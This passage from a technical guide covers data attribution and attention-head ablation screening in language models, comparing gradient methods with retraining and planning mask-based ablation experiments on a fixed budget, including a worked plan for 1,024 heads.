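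An additive screen is therefore a reasonable start for ordinary fine-tuning data, but not when the model can learn the same skill from several sources or when the behaviour depends on facts from more than one source. Heidari and colleagues used synthetic tasks and fine-tuning sets, so their results don't show how strongly websites or topics in a large pre-training dataset interact.

### Comparing gradients with retraining

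Gradient methods avoid training on many subsets of the data. An influence function, for example, estimates how the trained weights would change if one training example counted slightly less, and how that change would affect a test score. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) makes these calculations manageable by compressing each example's gradient with random projections. EK-FAC approximates the curvature information that influence functions need, and SOURCE approximates the effect of an example over the course of training.

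These methods still benefit from several trained models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that averaging over independently trained models makes gradient estimates more accurate and robust. Vary and colleagues show how to predict the accuracy of a large ensemble from a small one, which usually has two members. For TRAK on CIFAR-10 they used five members, because scores from single models were noisier.

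The usual measure of accuracy is the LDS, calculated from models retrained on random subsets. On the GPT-2 task, Vary and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.464 with EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models. They tested these scores against results averaged over five retrainings. Correcting for seed noise with the formula above raises the LDS to about 0.48.

A rough calculation shows how many retrainings a screen would need to match this. If *p* examples have additive effects and the experimenter estimates each one by comparing averages over *N* random halves, the predictions for new subsets have a correlation of about

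$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + p(v+1)/N}}$$

with the expected scores. The GPT-2 task had 4,656 chunks of training text, so a correlation of 0.48 would take about 2,000 retrainings, or 200 times as many models as EK-FAC used. A lasso could reduce this number if few chunks matter, and EK-FAC also has to calculate gradients for all the training text, but gradients clearly give more accuracy for a small budget.

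Retraining can be more accurate when a lot of computation is available. *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to select training data, notes that regression on retrained models converges to the true datamodel but is computationally demanding. A newer approach differentiates through the whole training process. Heidari and colleagues describe one such method, MAGIC (2025), and *DataMIL* (2025) uses the same kind of gradient instead of regression to choose data for training robots.

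Liaw and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Gunn with a proven error bound. If training meets the stability condition, the method can predict the effects of removing any *k* chosen subsets to within an error of ε, using a number of training runs roughly proportional to log(*k*)/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many runs, but covering many more subsets takes few extra runs. Each run needs more computation than ordinary training because it must track derivatives.

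Most gradient methods give each example a fixed score and predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) acknowledges that both classical influence functions and its own Bayesian version approximate group effects this way. These methods are therefore no better than an additive screen at showing that two sources can substitute for each other.

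A sensible compromise is to rank examples or groups with gradients and then retrain without the highest-ranked ones. In the CIFAR-10 illustration, removing 40 images with effects of 0.1 each would change the score by 4. Five retrainings with those images and five without would estimate this change with a standard deviation of about 1.2, precise enough to confirm that the shortlisted images affect the score.

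## Planning a screen with a fixed number of ablations

An experimenter who can run a few hundred ablations of a language model must decide before the first run what to put in place of an ablated component, how many components to ablate at once, how many prompts to score under each mask, and which design to use. The early decisions limit the later ones. For instance, a replacement value that badly disrupts the network rules out masks that ablate many heads.

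### What to put in place of an ablated head

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which overwriting a component can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information that the network needed, while spoofing adds misleading information, either because the new value belongs to a different prompt or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the network. In their example, a classifier with two possible inputs relies entirely on one component. If that component's information were only removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5. Replacing the component's value with the one from the other input makes the classifier give the wrong label a probability of 1, so its loss is infinite.

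To measure deletion alone, Li and Janson replace the component's value with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, a method they call optimal ablation. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower average loss, because a random value is a mixture of constants, none of which gives a lower average loss than the best one. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

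The comparison covered the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using prompts like "John gave a drink to". The table's second column gives each method's rank correlation with patching from a matched prompt that has different names. The third gives, for the median component, the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each method.

| Replacement value | Agreement with matched-prompt ranking | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss |
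|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.83 | 33% |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.83 | 18% |
| Optimal constant | 0.91 | 100% |
| Value from a matched prompt | 1 | 89% |

For the median component, zero ablation makes the effect look about nine times as large as optimal ablation does. The two methods also rank components quite differently, so the choice of method can change which components are shortlisted as well as the sizes of their measured effects.

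Optimal ablation is awkward to use in a screen because the best constant for one head depends on which other heads are ablated. Li and Janson consider it intractable to fit new constants for every set they might ablate. In their circuit searches, they trained one set of constants while the search varied what was ablated. An experimenter could do the same with random masks, but the training needs gradients and may take more computation than the screen itself.

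Their score also suits single components better than masks. It measures how far the predictions diverge from those of the intact model, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Ablating two heads that shift a logit equally therefore raises the score about four times as much as ablating either one alone. If the score were a logit difference, the two effects would add.

The experimenter may not want the replacement constant that gives the lowest loss. If a head adds the same useful value on every prompt, that constant supplies the value and the head looks unimportant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zero ablation, which removes the constant part too. The mean-ablation variants in the study often separated groups of heads only weakly. The study treats a large drop in performance under zero ablation only as evidence that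 the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less for heads with very strong effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation of these heads reduced performance by about 41% and mean ablation by 36%, with standard deviations of around 6. But the comparison covered only heads that had already been selected, so it doesn't show that a screen with mean ablation would have found the same five.

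A sensible default replacement value is the one from a matched prompt, or the mean if the task doesn't allow matched prompts. Retesting the final shortlist with a second replacement value takes only about one run per head and shows which findings depend on the choice.

The ablation code also needs checking. An attention layer multiplies the outputs of its heads by a matrix that mixes them, so zeroing a slice of the layer's final output removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this mistake with correct ablation before the mixing step, on a copying task. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the top five heads had no head in common.

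### How many heads to ablate at once

Suppose the network has 1,024 heads, as Llama-3.1-8B does, and the experimenter runs 200 random masks. The table shows how the share of heads ablated affects the data. The last column gives the standard deviation of an estimated effect due to measurement noise, relative to the standard deviation when half the heads are ablated.

| Share ablated | Heads off per run | Runs with a given head off | Runs with a given pair off | Relative noise |
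|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 51 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 102 | 20 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 256 | 50 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 512 | 100 | 50 | 1.0 |

If effects always added up, it would be best to ablate half the heads at a time. That would also be the best share for finding backup pairs. But a network with half its heads ablated may no longer show the behaviour at all.

Shah and colleagues studied this trade-off in their image classifiers. As they set more components to zero, accuracy fell steadily, and so did the correlation between the outputs before and after ablation. Ablating 15% of the components greatly reduced the accuracy of the two ResNets but not that of the vision transformer, so a share that suits one architecture may not suit another.

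They also found that a fitted model predicts best when the share of components ablated is close to the share ablated in the data used to fit it. Estimates from masks that turned off 5% of the components predicted small ablations better than estimates from 10% masks, which were better for large ablations. An experimenter who wants to prune a network should therefore use masks that turn off more components than one who wants to know what each head does in the intact network.

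A milder ablation can be applied to a larger share of components at once. Shah and colleagues tried halving the output of each filter in a small ResNet instead of setting it to zero. Even with 30% of the filters halved, the outputs remained highly correlated with those of the intact network. The resulting estimates also predicted the effects of setting filters to zero. This result comes from one small network, and halving could miss a component whose output must fall by more than half before later layers respond.

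The share also biases estimates of single-ablation effects. Kramár and colleagues showed that the expected estimate is the effect of ablating the head alone plus the share times the sum of the head's interactions.

Estimates at two shares can thus separate the two quantities. If a head's estimated effect is −1.5 at a share of 5% and −1.0 at 10%, extending the line back to zero gives −2.0 for the head alone. Extending the line magnifies noise, so it is worth doing only for heads on a shortlist. It also assumes that heads interact only in pairs.

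### A pilot at several shares

A small pilot is the safest way to choose the share. The experimenter could draw four random masks at each of five shares, such as 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and score them all on the same prompts. With pairwise interactions, the average score at share *q* is

$$\beta_0 + q\sum_j \beta_j + q^2\sum_{j<k}\beta_{jk}.$$

If the candidates' effects add up, the average score across masks falls in a straight line as the share of candidates ablated grows. Suppose the intact model scores 10, and the average is 9 with 5% ablated, 8 with 10% and 6 with 20%. On a straight line, the average would be 2 at 40%. An actual average of 5.5 would mean that the effects had stopped adding up somewhere between 20% and 40%. Four masks per share give only a rough average, but the comparison between shares is more precise if each larger mask contains the smaller one.

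The experimenter should also check, as Shah and colleagues did, that the scores on individual prompts still correlate with the intact model's. A reasonable choice is the largest share at which this correlation stays high and the averages stay near the line.

The pilot can also show that a score is too near its minimum or maximum to measure an ablation's effect well. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* gives two examples. On an arithmetic task, the model's accuracy was 0%, so no ablation could lower it. On a copying task, it was 99.5%, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. A continuous score such as the logit difference avoids the second problem and may help with the first.

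### Masks against prompts

With 18,000 forward passes, we can test 300 masks on 60 prompts each or 18,000 masks on one prompt each. More masks are better for estimating average effects, for the same reason that new training subsets are better than extra random seeds.

The number of masks is often the limit, because the hardware can process many prompts in one batch under the same mask. Using the same prompts throughout also shows how hundreds of masks affect the model's output on each prompt, which matters if different prompts depend on different heads.

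Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that averaging over prompts can merge several mechanisms into one. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's performance it reproduced, where 1 means all of it. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit 0.12 on addition. A good average score across prompts therefore doesn't mean that the model uses only one mechanism.

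The same problem can occur within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared circuits from 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit worked for the other variant in only 43 pairs, while only one did in 86 pairs and neither did in seven. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

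This is good evidence that circuits depend on the choice of prompts, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms are entirely different. The median overlap in connections was only modestly lower for pairs that failed in both directions (0.45) than for pairs that worked in both (0.54).

Rai and colleagues recommend grouping prompts before averaging. They cluster the prompts by gradient-based scores for each connection and treat the clusters as hypotheses to test. In a screen with random masks, the experimenter could save each prompt's score under every mask and group the prompts by those scores, without computing gradients. The scores of two prompts that depend on the same heads should rise and fall together from mask to mask.

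Grouping prompts can also reduce the number of masks needed. Suppose half the prompts depend on five heads and the other half on five different ones. The average over all prompts then has ten active heads, each with half its real effect, and the lasso threshold for 1,024 heads is about 138 masks. Analysed separately, each group has five active heads at full strength and a threshold of about 69 masks, and the same masks can be used for both.

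Effects can also differ in sign between prompts. Kramár and colleagues often saw this in their drink prompts, so they average the absolute values of their gradient estimates. Doing this with noisy estimates for single prompts would make inert heads look active, because the absolute value of a random error is always positive. Fitting each group of prompts separately avoids this, provided the signs agree within each group.

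### Matching the design to the situation

The best design depends mainly on whether the runs can happen in sequence, what the experimenter knows about the signs of the heads' effects, and how many heads are likely to matter.

| Situation | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients available, many small components, interest in single ablations | Gradient ranking, ablation of the top components, random masks for the rest | One backward pass scores every component, and the masks can expose large misses |
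| All runs at once, signs unknown, few active | Random masks with a lasso | The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the list, and opposite effects don't hide each other |
| All runs at once, at least half as many runs as candidates | Computer-optimised masks with a lasso | Optimising can remove about half or more of the average squared correlation |
| All runs at once, signs known | Masks with small positive correlations | The lasso shrinks the active effects less |
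| Runs in sequence, signs known, little noise, very few active | Repeated splitting | Each result can rule out a large group |
| Two rounds, signs unknown, little noise | Small random groups, each ablated alone, then their members | Few heads are off at once, and two opposed heads rarely share a group |
| Several rounds, noisy scores | Random masks, dropping candidates between rounds | Later runs disturb the network less |
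| Strong interactions expected, thousands of runs | Random masks with a large share off, analysed with boosted trees | Joint effects appear only when several candidates are off together |
| Many active candidates | One-at-a-time ablation, or an orthogonal design if scores are noisy | A sparse fit no longer saves runs |

For 1,024 heads, the last row applies from about 75 active heads, where the lasso threshold exceeds the 1,025 runs that one-at-a-time testing takes.

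If some ablations take much more computation than others, the experimenter can use the results so far to choose which to run next. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that model biological cells, where each ablation requires retraining. It sorts possible ablations into families and favours those that have had large effects for little computing time, with a bonus for families it has rarely tried. It identified the critical components with 93.3% accuracy in three code repositories. The approach should work best when ablations in the same family have similar effects.

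### A plan for 1,024 heads and 300 masks

The following plan is an untested illustration. The experimenter has 1,024 heads, can run at most 300 masks, and expects about ten heads to be active, with effects of unknown sign. Each active head changes the score by at least 2, and the noise in a run has a standard deviation of 0.5. The replacement value is the mean.

There are about 2^78.1 ways to choose ten heads from 1,024, so even perfect yes/no tests would need at least 79 runs. Without noise, the lasso threshold is 2 × 10 × log(1,014), or about 140 runs. A budget of 300 runs is therefore enough to screen the heads and check the results, whereas testing every head once would take 1,024 runs.

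| Stage | Masks | Heads off in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 2% to 40% of all heads |
| Screen | 180 | 10% of all heads, at random |
| Follow-up | 60 | mostly about half of a shortlist of 27 |
| Confirmation | 40 | up to ten heads, on fresh prompts |

**Screening (200 masks).** Suppose the pilot points to a share of 10%. Its four masks at that share and the 180 new ones make 184. Noise and a penalty that takes 1.5 off each effect raise the lasso threshold to about 156 masks, so 184 leaves a small margin. The experimenter groups the prompts, fits a lasso to each group, and keeps the 27 heads with the largest coefficients across all groups. About 17 of these heads will probably be inert.

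Two-stage group testing would also fit the budget. With groups of 11 heads, it would take about 200 runs on average and never ablate more than about 1% of the heads at once. It is the better choice if the scores have almost no noise and all prompts use the same heads. With the noise assumed here, the estimate of a group's effect would have a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with about 0.12 for a single head's effect once the joint fit includes the right heads. The same random-mask runs can also be used for several groups of prompts, whereas group testing would need a separate second stage for each group of prompts.

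The follow-up uses 60 masks. A 28-run Plackett–Burman design fits 27 heads exactly. Adding the mirror image of each run makes 56 runs and keeps pairwise interactions from biasing the main-effect estimates. All other heads stay intact, so a typical run ablates 13 or 14 heads. Each estimate now has a standard deviation of about 0.13, small enough to distinguish effects of 2 from effects near zero. The remaining four masks are enough to test one suspicious pair directly.

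**Confirmation (40 masks).** This stage uses prompts that played no part in choosing the heads. Li and Subramani did this with 200 held-out prompts, and matched their random control sets to the circuits by type of component as well as size. If ten heads survive the follow-up, the 40 masks could be:

- one run with every head intact and one with all ten off
- ten runs that each ablate one of the ten heads
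- ten runs that each ablate nine of them and leave one intact
- 18 runs that each ablate ten random heads from outside the shortlist, with the same number from each layer as the real set

The single ablations show which heads matter in the intact network, and the runs that leave one head intact can reveal backup heads within the shortlist.

Several control sets are better than one, because random heads can matter too. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by 6% on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the ten chosen heads were no more important than random ones, ablating them would have a 1 in 19 chance of causing a larger drop than all 18 controls. Control sets that don't overlap also test 180 of the other heads, and a large change from ablating one set would suggest that the screen had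 missed something.

Several kinds of cause would probably escape this plan:

- **Backup pairs.** At a share of 10%, the backup heads 30 and 31 from earlier would each have an average effect of only 0.5, and about two of the 184 masks would ablate both.
- **Heads that matter on few prompts.** A head with an effect of 5 on a tenth of the prompts also averages 0.5, so the screen finds it only if those prompts form their own group.
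- **Many small contributions.** The penalty removes heads with effects well below 2, even if together they account for much of the behaviour.
- **Constant contributions.** Mean ablation preserves whatever a head adds on every prompt.
- **Anything that isn't a head.** The masks never ablate MLP layers.

The plan also depends on the guess that ten heads are active. If 20 were active, the threshold would be about 276 masks even without noise, and the shortlist could omit several active heads. Poor predictions for new random masks would be a sign of this problem. The experimenter could then move the 60 follow-up masks into the screen, but it would still have fewer than 276.
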